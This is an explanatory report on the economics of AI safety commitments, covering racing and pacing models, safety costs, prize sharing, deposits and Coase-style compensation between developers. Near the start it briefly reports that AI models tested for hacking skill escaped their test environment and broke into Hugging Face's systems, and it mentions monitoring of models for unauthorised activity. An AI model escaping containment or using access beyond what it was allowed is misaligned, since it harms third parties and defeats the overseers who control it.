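# Securing costly AI safety commitments through bargaining and compensation

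## Why developers spend too little on shared safety

A frontier AI developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Making such a model safer requires the developer to give up money, computing power, time or market position, while much of the benefit goes to customers, the public and rival developers. Researchers in economics and AI policy have therefore asked whether developers could agree to share this burden, and whether the parties that gain most from such an agreement could compensate those that lose. Governments face a similar problem with carbon emissions, as do fishing fleets with shared fish stocks. The question became more pressing for AI in 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused some of its training and held back a new model for safety reasons.

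### What safety costs a developer

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. In August, early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and left its largest planned run on hold. It also extended the systems that monitor its models for unauthorised activity, which need roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI says it will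 not bill customers for this, so the company bears the cost itself. In late September, OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described the delay as part of a wider push in the industry to slow down.

Safety cost is whatever a developer gives up to make its systems safer. Computing power is a large part of it, because the same chips can serve customers, train stronger models or run safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the AI race on the constraint that a chip in use for one of these purposes is unavailable for the others. The cost can be smaller than it first appears. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59.2 percent in a week,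 but according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), other models took up about 85 percent of the difference. The restriction slowed work on the company's strongest model but left few of its chips idle.

Safety training can also make a model less capable, a loss researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which a team further trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. Better safety scores came with larger losses in general ability. The size of the tax depends on the method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to a model's ordinary training data improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Developers are more likely to adopt a technique when the tax is low, so research that lowers the tax also shrinks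 the problem that bargaining has to solve.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then all at OpenAI, added two costs that don't appear in a company's accounts. One is revenue from products that a company declines to build, such as certain kinds of facial recognition. The other is the advantage of being first to market, which may let a company lock in customers and buy up scarce talent, data and hardware. They conceded that late entrants often do better, because they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model both effects in *AI Safety and Competition*. First-mover advantages can lead firms to release products prematurely, but firms may also wait while their rivals experiment.

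### Where the benefit goes

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the party that causes it. If a catastrophe would ruin three developers equally, a developer that reduces the risk counts only a third of the industry's benefit as its own, and none of the public's. Gan calls the opposite case the hazard externality, where each developer gains from its own speed but bears only part of the added danger.

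Some safety work produces a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which nobody can be prevented from using. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare it to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. A published method for detecting when a model is lying is a fair example, since every developer can use it. The developer that paid for the research cannot charge the rest, so each has an incentive to wait for someone else to pay, which economists call free riding. Safety research also tends to have high upfront fixed costs, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that large spillovers combined with such costs are the standard argument for public research grants.

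Not all safety work is a public good. It requires chips, money and specialists, which are scarce, and whoever has them can keep them from others. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives a company or a state a reason to keep them secret. A powerful state may also gain enough from a public good to supply it alone. And plenty of safety work pays for itself, because customers will not buy, for example, a customer-service chatbot that insults people. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models the supply chain and finds that competition among firms that build products on a general AI model usually raises their safety spending above the level that would maximise industry profit. The company that trains the underlying model may still underinvest, because it does not receive the full value its safety work creates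 for the other firms.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate how much safety spending would be enough, starting from the values that governments already use when they regulate dangerous products. If society values preventing one death at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's economic output per head in the United States. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, depending on how effectively the money reduces the risk. In most of the full model's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Gilson also reports that justified spending averages slightly more than 8% of GDP over ten million simulations,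 but is zero in about a third of them, where the risk is negligible or spending does nothing to reduce it.

Jones estimates what society should pay for safety. Developers bargaining among themselves would agree to spend less, because even a deal that served all of them perfectly could ignore their customers and everybody else. Gan defines coordination as maximising the developers' joint payoff, which leaves out consumers' gains and outsiders' losses. A bargain between developers can correct the harm they do to one another, but somebody has to represent the public, as a regulator or as a party that pays, to account for the effects on everyone else.

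### Why the usual incentives fall short

Most industries sell reasonably safe products without any agreement between competitors. Askell and colleagues attributed this to buyers, who avoid dangerous goods or pay less for them, courts, which make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators, which set minimum standards. Drug companies also race each other to market, but outside pressures have made safety failures expensive for them.

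In 2019 the three authors thought each of these pressures was weaker for AI. Customers cannot inspect a neural network, and waiting to see which products fail is a poor strategy if a failure might be irreversible. Liability law is poorly suited to diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, and a disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Regulators knew too little about the technology, and companies could move to another country. Regulatory pressure has grown since then. The European Union, South Korea and California have all passed AI laws, though much of what they require concerns transparency, and it is too early to assess in detail how they will affect actual risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

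Competition can then reduce whatever safety the other pressures still support. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have reason to cut theirs. Once all have done so, their relative positions are much the same, but their systems are more dangerous. Askell and colleagues called this a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took care, but each expects to do better by not taking care. Companies in that position may welcome regulation, and UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms sometimes support common constraints because these ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

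The 2019 argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage and that companies care only about profit. Its authors did not believe the second assumption but adopted it as a kind of worst case.

### Two developers and two choices

An example with made-up numbers shows where agreements become difficult. Developer A, the leader, and developer B each choose Safe (bearing the safety cost) or Fast (skipping it). Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, in a common unit such as billions of dollars. Each payoff includes that developer's own expected losses from accidents.

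| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 5, 8 | 2, 9 |
| **A chooses Fast** | 9, 1 | 6, 3 |

If B chooses Safe, A gets 9 from Fast and 5 from Safe. If B chooses Fast, A gets 6 from Fast and 2 from Safe. B also does better with Fast, getting 9 rather than 8 if A chooses Safe, and 3 rather than 1 if A chooses Fast. Since Fast is each developer's best choice whatever the other does, both will choose Fast. This result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing its own choice alone.

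Racing gives the two developers a combined payoff of 9, while joint restraint, in which both bear the safety cost, gives 13. The difference comes from externalities, because neither developer has any reason to count how its caution benefits the other. Starting from a race, if A switched to Safe, A would lose 4 and B would gain 6. If B then switched as well, B would lose 1 and A would gain 3.

Jones, in the interview with Gilson, called the AI race a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In that game each party does best by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. Two evenly matched developers might well be in one, but A and B are not, because A gets 6 from the race and only 5 from joint restraint. A loses 4 through its own caution and gains only 3 from B's.

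If A and B promise each other to be Safe, A can gain 4 by breaking its promise while B keeps its own, and B can gain 1 by breaking its promise while A keeps its own. Neither therefore has a reason to keep its promise or to believe the other's. They need a commitment device, an arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible or worse for the developer than keeping it. For example, a developer could deposit money in advance and forfeit it if inspectors find a secret training run.

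Even if promises were unbreakable, A would have no reason to sign. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if there is no deal, here 6 for A and 3 for B. Joint restraint would give A less than that. Moving from racing to restraint therefore raises the total but is not a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. An example of a Pareto improvement would be two developers swapping safety test results at no loss to either. The remedy is a transfer, a payment from one party to another, in cash or in kind, as part of the deal. B could give A money or time on its chips. B gains 5 from joint restraint, so it could cover A's loss of 1 and still come out ahead. The payment does not fix the first weakness, because B would still do better by paying and then racing.

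### Conditions that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues wrote the same kind of table with letters in place of numbers and worked out when a developer would cooperate. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will choose Safe. A should choose Safe if its expected payoff from doing so is the higher one, which with the numbers above means

5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 9*p* + 6(1 − *p*).

The right side is larger by 4 at every value of *p*. Complete trust in B would not move A at all.

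The three authors thought that five factors favour cooperation. The first is trust, and the other four concern the payoffs in the inequality. Developers are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from joint safety ("shared upside") and lose more if everyone is careless ("shared downside"). They are also more likely to cooperate when a company loses little by being the only careful one ("low exposure") and gains little by being the only careless one ("low advantage"). OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short version for general readers, takes its examples from older industries. A manufacturer gains nothing by departing from the USB standard, because its plugs would not fit most devices. Electronics firms that switched to lead-free solder to sell in the EU had little to fear from a competitor that kept using lead, since that competitor could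 not sell there. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own inspectorate, because one operator's failure can damage all the others.

If one payoff changes, trust can lead both developers to choose Safe. Suppose that customers and regulators punish any developer that races alone, so that its payoff falls by 5, from 9 to 4. A now does better with Safe if it thinks B is more than 80 percent likely to choose Safe too, while B does better with Safe if it thinks the chance that A will choose Safe is more than one in three. Joint restraint is now an equilibrium, so it will last once both developers expect it. Joint racing is still an equilibrium, and A still prefers it to joint restraint.

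Askell and colleagues found hope in the fact that real races run over many rounds, because a company that cuts corners this year can expect its rivals to retaliate next year. They added that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, and that companies may be unable to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. They focused mainly on races in which every company prefers joint restraint to a free-for-all. They gave only one sentence, in a footnote, to cases where cooperation creates more value in total but leaves one side worse off. They wrote that cooperation becomes more likely in such cases if the two sides can bargain and redistribute the gains.

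## When a joint slowdown leaves every developer better off: models of the race

Since 2019, economists have built models of when developers prefer joint restraint to a race, and when that preference is enough to slow them down. The results look contradictory at first. In one model, a greater risk of disaster makes two rivals more willing to hold back, while in another it widens the range of cases in which they rush to release a system they expect to do them more harm than good.

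### Racing and pacing

In September 2026, as the heads of several AI developers were calling for slower development, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether profit-maximising companies could slow down without government intervention. In their model, two developers can advance at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced developer stays at or below the threshold. Once that developer passes the threshold, a disaster could strike at any time and permanently end both developers' profits. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

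A developer's profit at any moment is

exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability),

where α is greater than β and both are positive. Its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Equal progress by both makes both profits grow at the rate α − β. Development itself costs nothing in the model, so the price of pacing is slower growth.

The simplest case has the same hazard λ everywhere above the threshold, the hazard being the rate per year at which disaster strikes. Suppose that the developers start level with each other and with the threshold, that each earns 1 a year, and that they discount future profits at a rate *r*. If both pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the developers live with the hazard. The two streams of profit are worth

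joint pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

joint racing: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ).

The hazard works like extra discounting, because profits due after a disaster never arrive. Comparing the two expressions, joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right side is the growth that the developers give up by pacing. If α − β = 0.1, *g* = 0.5, *r* = 0.15 and λ = 0.08, pacing lowers growth by five percentage points a year and avoids a roughly 8% annual chance of losing everything. Pacing is worth 10 to each developer, and racing is worth about 7.7. Moving from a race to joint restraint is a Pareto improvement here, and no developer needs a transfer to agree to it.

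### Why both may still race

The comparison between 10 and 7.7 covers only what the developers could do together. Working out what one would do alone requires separate values for α and β, say 0.3 and 0.2. If its rival kept pacing whatever happened, a developer would get about 33 from racing, more than three times the value of joint pacing. Only the rival's reaction deters it. If the rival notices the acceleration at once and starts racing too, the developer gets the 7.7 of a joint race, which is less than the 10 it would get from joint pacing.

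Fudenberg and Koh proved that when developers can see each other's actions instantly, joint pacing can last as an equilibrium under the same condition that makes it better than joint racing. They sustain it with a grim trigger strategy, in which both developers pace until either one departs from pacing, and then both race forever.

Racing can be an equilibrium under the same conditions. If a rival races regardless, a developer that starts level with it would lose profit by slowing down without reducing the danger, because the rival's system will be above the threshold anyway. Two developers who would both prefer 10 can therefore be stuck at 7.7, and neither can escape by slowing down first.

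| Hazard | What can last | With α = 0.3, β = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.05 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | Above 0.15 |

Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a developer at the threshold prefers to pace even if its rival would never retaliate. The middle region, where both outcomes are possible, is wider when each developer's progress does more damage to the other's profit. If α were 0.12 and β were 0.02, the difference would still be 0.1 and pacing would still be worth 10, but the upper cutoff would fall to 0.06, so a hazard of 0.08 would rule out perpetual racing.

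Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, since the developers give up less growth by keeping pace with it. At *g* = 0.8, pacing beats racing at any hazard above 0.02. This is a good argument for public spending on safety research, even where the developers are expected to do the bargaining themselves. However, when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive even if safety research moves almost as fast as the developers can.

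In the middle region, each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An agreement could help simply by assuring each of what the other will do, and a payment would add little. Below the lower cutoff, both developers earn more by racing, so an agreement would not benefit them. The public might still prefer that they slow down, because the developers in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the developers also counted everyone else's losses.

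### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers often work for months with models that nobody outside has seen. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and releasing it. The capability earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is released. A developer that secretly accelerates can therefore build a lead before the rival finds out. The rival then races too, but at the same top speed, so it never catches up.

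The longer the lag, the more a developer gains by cheating. In the example with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, a secret race is worth about 8.5 with a lag of one year and 10.6 with a lag of four years. Pacing is worth 10, so it holds for lags of up to about 3.1 years. That limit depends heavily on the hazard. At a hazard of 0.055, just above the lower cutoff, joint pacing is still slightly better for both developers than joint racing, but it breaks down if capabilities stay hidden for more than about six months.

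Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as the nonprofit METR work inside the company. In this middle region, each developer offers the other openness as part of the bargain. Above the upper cutoff, developers have no wish to cheat, so pacing can last however long the lag is.

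### Paying a leader to wait

All of this assumes that the developers start level. A leader has more to lose, because if it keeps to the threshold, a follower still below it can race without risk until it catches up. In the example, a leader at the threshold accepts losing its lead if the follower needs less than about 3.1 years to catch up. If the follower needs longer, the leader prefers to race, even at an 8% annual risk of disaster.

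Suppose the follower needs five years. The model's formulas then give the following values, measured in years of the profit each developer would earn if both had the leader's present capability.

| | Both race | Leader waits, then both pace |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| Follower | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| Total | 16.3 | 20.0 |

The leader loses 1.4 by waiting and the follower gains 5.1. Developers A and B were in the same position in the earlier example, where joint restraint raised the total but left the leader worse off. Fudenberg and Koh's model does not include payments, but any transfer between 1.4 and 5.1 from the follower to the leader would make both better off than a race. The case for compensation is therefore strongest when one developer is well ahead.

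The leader is also more reluctant to slow down if it is already far above the threshold, because it would have to stop and wait for safety research to catch up, forgoing growth and living with the danger in the meantime. Beyond a certain distance above the threshold, even two evenly matched developers would rather keep racing, so developers that want a deal have reason to make one early.

A weakness of the model for pricing safety is that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the developers do, so they can wait for safety but cannot get more of it by spending money.

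### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The firms' central choice is how to divide resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve a firm's chance of building AGI first, while resources put into safety delay AGI but lower the risk that it causes a catastrophe.

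When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The three economists also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until their number passes a critical level, beyond which they expect AGI to do them more harm than good but still race. Dziuda explained in an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". With that many firms, an enforceable agreement to stop should be in every firm's interest.

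Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe, given that AGI arrives, depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can lower that risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because the firms have room to spend on safety as well as on capability, but raise it when there are more. A government that wanted to compensate developers for safety work with free computing power would therefore need to know how many firms are in the race. Dziuda suggested combining support for developers with a limit on their number.

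Gan uses illustrative numbers to calculate how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period of rapid progress. Under a common rule for all developers, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A developer racing against one rival requires 5.0 points, against two rivals 8.3, and against three rivals 10.6. The threshold rises because each additional rival gives a developer another competitor to take the commercial prize from, and leaves it bearing a smaller share of the danger that its own speed creates.

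In Gan's calibration, two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% risk of catastrophe. Three put in 50% and face a 75% risk, while four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. The figures for three developers are assumptions taken from a published scenario, and Gan fitted the rest of the model to them, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. He also assumes that adding developers does not in itself make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. If each developer adds its own danger, having more of them can lead each to race less hard, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

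### One developer's commitment to caution

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that UChicago News described, firms may welcome common constraints, and a single firm also has a reason to constrain itself. If one firm can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving slowly, its rivals feel less pressure to keep up, so they slow down too. The firm gives up some of its chance of winning but faces a smaller risk of catastrophe from its rivals, and all the firms can end up better off. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government-backed AI project that put safety ahead of speed could have the same effect on private developers.

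Gan finds that rivals do not always respond this way. When one developer slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more at stake, which makes a further gain from speed proportionally less important. But when several rivals remain and none is close to certain of winning, a month's head start also changes the odds more than before. With only two developers, the first effect, which slows rivals, is always stronger. With three, a small slowdown by one developer slows its rivals only if the commercial prize is worth more than three times what each developer would have without winning it. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times that amount.

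Deep restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's three-developer case, one developer cuts capability research almost to zero, and the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three had cut as deeply as the first, it would have fallen to 6%, so one developer's restraint achieves about 27% of the benefit of joint restraint. A mere promise by all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. The benefit that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe therefore requires a credible commitment, made through some device that the rivals can see and believe.

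### When the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at the end of the race, when either of two rivals could deploy AGI. Whoever goes first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S* and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − π it is unsafe, and each of the two suffers a loss *D*. Their expected payoffs are

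leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A rival prefers to go first once the leader's payoff is the higher of the two. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Both sides therefore want to deploy first as soon as the system is worth more than

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π),

which Tan calls the pre-emption threshold. The cost of the disaster, however large, has no effect on it.

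Setting the leader's payoff to zero gives the private break-even point, below which the leader expects to lose by deploying:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

Setting the sum of both payoffs to zero gives what Tan calls the social threshold:

*V* = (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) / π.

The loss counts twice here because both rivals suffer it. Despite the name "social", the formula still leaves out everyone except the two rivals.

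With *I* = 1 and π = 0.8, the thresholds are as follows.

| | *D* = 10, no sharing | *D* = 20, no sharing | *D* = 10, follower gets 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | 1.25 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Private break-even | 3.75 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Social | 6.25 | 11.25 | 6.25 |

Suppose that *D* is 10, the winner keeps everything and the system is worth 3. The leader expects to lose 0.6 if it deploys the system and 2 if it lets the rival deploy it. Each side therefore rushes to deploy, even though it expects a loss from doing so. Tan calls the range between the pre-emption threshold and the private break-even point the "suicide region". Doubling *D* leaves the lower end of the range at 1.25 and raises the upper end from 3.75 to 6.25, so a more dangerous technology leads to reckless deployment in more cases.

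A developer that considers itself more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of building a safe system at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, its pre-emption threshold falls from 1.25 to zero. It would deploy a commercially worthless system just to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan points out that such a developer becomes more impatient as its estimate of the disaster grows. He therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

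### Deposits and shared prizes

Tan proposes to change the payoffs in two ways. The first is a deposit that the leader posts before deployment and can lose. Because only the leader risks the money, it does not cancel out. In his formula, a deposit of 2*D* raises the pre-emption threshold exactly to the social one. With *D* = 10, the deposit would be 20 and the threshold 6.25. A smaller deposit of 5 would still raise the threshold to 2.5.

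Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and sees the deposit as better suited to severe accidents that leave courts and banks working. He describes a rule under which a developer forfeits the deposit whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong, but in his formula the developer loses it only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a probability of 0.2 in the example. If forfeiture for uncertified deployment were certain, a deposit of 4 would have the same effect as one of 20. That is still an enormous sum when *D* is a global disaster, but the difference matters for smaller disasters. Tan also acknowledges that a developer might consider even a very large deposit worth losing to dominate its rival.

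Prize sharing works on the other side of the comparison by making it less costly to come second. The best-known proposal of this kind is the Windfall Clause, under which developers would promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. Tan's formula for the share that makes the pre-emption threshold equal to the social one is

*S*\* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*).

In the example this is 2/5, or 0.4, which matches the last column of the table, where all three thresholds meet at 6.25. The algebra confirms that the thresholds coincide at the optimal share for any values of *I*, π and *D*. At that share, a leader no longer deploys at an expected loss. It also takes account of the follower's losses, because it has given away enough of the prize to make waiting equally attractive.

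Giving the follower a modest share of 0.2 raises the pre-emption threshold only from 1.25 to about 2.1, and most of the improvement comes between 0.3 and 0.4. The right share also depends on how bad the disaster would be. If *D* is really 20, the correct share is 0.44, and a contract that fixes it at 0.4 leaves the pre-emption threshold at 6.25 instead of 11.25. The optimal share approaches one half as the danger grows but never reaches it. Tan argues for erring on the high side, since the loss from waiting too long is finite.

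Gan's calibration also supports prize sharing. He calculates what three developers would do if speed did not affect who won the prize, which in his formulas is equivalent to an advance agreement to divide the prize equally. The developers would still choose their speeds separately, and each would ignore most of the danger it created for the others. Even so, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, compared with 6% under a common rule. If Gan assumes instead that a full-speed race carries a 25% risk, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Sharing the prize would thus achieve most of what a common rule would without anyone monitoring how fast the developers go, although someone would still have to make the winner pay the others.

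### Whether a pause prevents the disaster

Greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model and more reckless deployment in Tan's, because the models differ in what happens after a developer decides to wait. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys an equally risky system, so waiting does nothing to prevent the disaster, and a rational developer ignores a danger it cannot affect. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the rival waits too, and the danger disappears. A developer with a lead can even remove the danger on its own for a time, because no other system is above the safety threshold.

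Tan's cancellation also occurs in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If two developers are level and one is certain to race, the other faces the same hazard at any speed, so the hazard doesn't affect its choice. But Fudenberg and Koh allow a rival to respond to what it sees, while Tan assumes the rival will deploy. He contrasts his race with nuclear deterrence, where a side that holds its fire survives as long as the other side also holds its fire. If waiting were as safe in his AI example, the threshold for going first would be 3.75 and would rise with *D*.

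*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, presents a simpler model that covers both situations. Two countries each choose between a cautious programme and an accelerated one. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c* from the added risk. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 10 and reaching it second is worth 2. Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first, and a country that is cautious alone has a one in four chance. One country's expected payoffs are then:

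| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious, *c* = 1** | 6 | 3 |
| **Accelerated, *c* = 1** | 7 | 5 |
| **Cautious, *c* = 3** | 6 | 1 |
| **Accelerated, *c* = 3** | 5 | 3 |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 2 at either level of danger. The cost *c* arises anyway and cancels, as in Tan's model. If the rival is cautious, a country can avoid *c* by being cautious too, and then the danger matters. At *c* = 1 it still gains 1 by accelerating, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At *c* = 3 it loses 1 by accelerating, so joint caution is an equilibrium, though joint acceleration remains one as well. The dividing line is

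*c* = (0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *R*),

where *W* and *R* are the values of arriving first and second, and *x* is the lone cautious country's chance of arriving first. Here that comes to 2. The formula also shows where prize sharing would help in this model. Moving part of the winner's gain to the loser narrows the gap between *W* and *R*, and a smaller danger is then enough to support joint caution.

Tan replied that RAND's model describes countries before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. The distinction is fair, but it means that his pessimism about voluntary pauses follows largely from his assumption about the rival. If the rival would stop when it saw the other side stop, his central comparison does not apply. If the rival would deploy within weeks whatever happened, Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium is unattainable, and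 only a change in the payoffs can help.

Real cases may well lie between these two. In Gan's model, each developer's system adds to the danger, so one developer's pause reduces it even if nobody else pauses. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the extensions their model needs, because they treat one accelerating country as just as dangerous as two.

The models also differ on transparency. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can sustain pacing more easily when they see each other's internal progress, because they can retaliate quickly. Tan agrees that transparency reduces the pressure to race early on, when a leader can confirm that its rival is far behind, but he expects it to increase that pressure near the end. A developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first, since there will be no later round in which to retaliate. He therefore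 recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing, so that the developer in second place has less to fear.

Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a race of uncertain length. In each period there is some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game, and until then both countries earn ordinary returns from their AI programmes. Joint caution can be an equilibrium even at *c* = 1, without any threat of retaliation, provided that a cautious country earns sufficiently more per period than it would by accelerating alone. With the numbers above and a period of one year, the extra income must exceed 0.11 a year if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and 1 if the chance is 50%. Abraham and colleagues do not discuss who might provide this income, but a government could do so by paying developers each year that they remain cautious. The payment would be small while AGI was distant and would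 have to rise steeply as AGI approached.

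## How compensation works: transfers, shared winnings and subsidies

A developer that is well ahead may slow down only if somebody pays it. The classic argument for such payments comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a steel mill dirties a nearby laundry's washing. If cleaner production would cost the mill less than it would save the laundry, the laundry can pay the mill to clean up, and any price between the two amounts leaves both better off. Coase argued in 1960 that rational parties should reach such deals on their own if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing.

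Economists call this the Coase theorem. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give a modern version, which also requires that everyone has complete information and that the law perfectly protects everyone's rights. Voluntary bargaining should then produce an efficient outcome, which here means one with the highest possible combined payoff for the parties. Medema (2020), reviewing sixty years of debate about the theorem, notes that some economists accept versions that others consider demonstrably false. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) found that environmental economics textbooks disagree about its practical value, with six treating it as an intellectual curiosity of little use in real life.

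In the earlier example of developers A and B, racing gives A 6 and B 3, while joint restraint gives A 5 and B 8. A is free to race, so B has to pay for A's restraint. If the law instead let B veto a race, A would have to buy B's permission. They could not agree on a price, because A would gain only 1 from racing and B would lose 5. By Coase's reasoning, both cases end in joint restraint, and the law only determines whether B has to pay A for it.

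### The price of A's restraint

B gains 5 from joint restraint and A loses 1, so any payment from B to A between 1 and 5 leaves both at least as well off as racing. Coase's argument does not determine where in that range the payment will fall. One common answer is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what each would get without a deal.

| Payment from B to A | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's gain × B's gain |
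|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The product is highest at a payment of 3, which leaves A with 8 and B with 5. Each gains 2 compared with racing. Because money can pass freely between them, the Nash solution splits the joint gain of 4 equally.

The price depends on what each side would get without a deal. If *a* and *b* are the disagreement payoffs of A and B, the Nash solution sets the payment at

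(*a* − *b* + 3) / 2.

A can get a larger payment by making a race better for itself or worse for B. Suppose A could spend 0.5 on extra chips that would raise its racing payoff from 6 to 8. The payment would rise from 3 to 4, giving A a net gain of 0.5. The chips would make nobody safer, and A would buy them only to improve its bargaining position.

### Why freely made offers can fail

Coase's argument works well when harm runs in one direction, as from the mill to the laundry. Developers in a race harm each other, and each can make offers to the other. Jackson and Wilkie studied this situation under ideal conditions in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; final version published in 2005). In their model, the players know all the payoffs and can make binding, public promises to pay each other depending on what they both do. The outcome can still be inefficient, even though these promises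 cost nothing to make or enforce.

In their main example, two people can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person, and the second is worth another 3. Each nets 2 if both contribute and nothing if neither does. A lone contributor loses 1 while the other person gains 4, so neither contributes. The obvious remedy is for each to offer the other 2 for contributing. If both offers stand, neither gains by holding back, and each can end up with 2.

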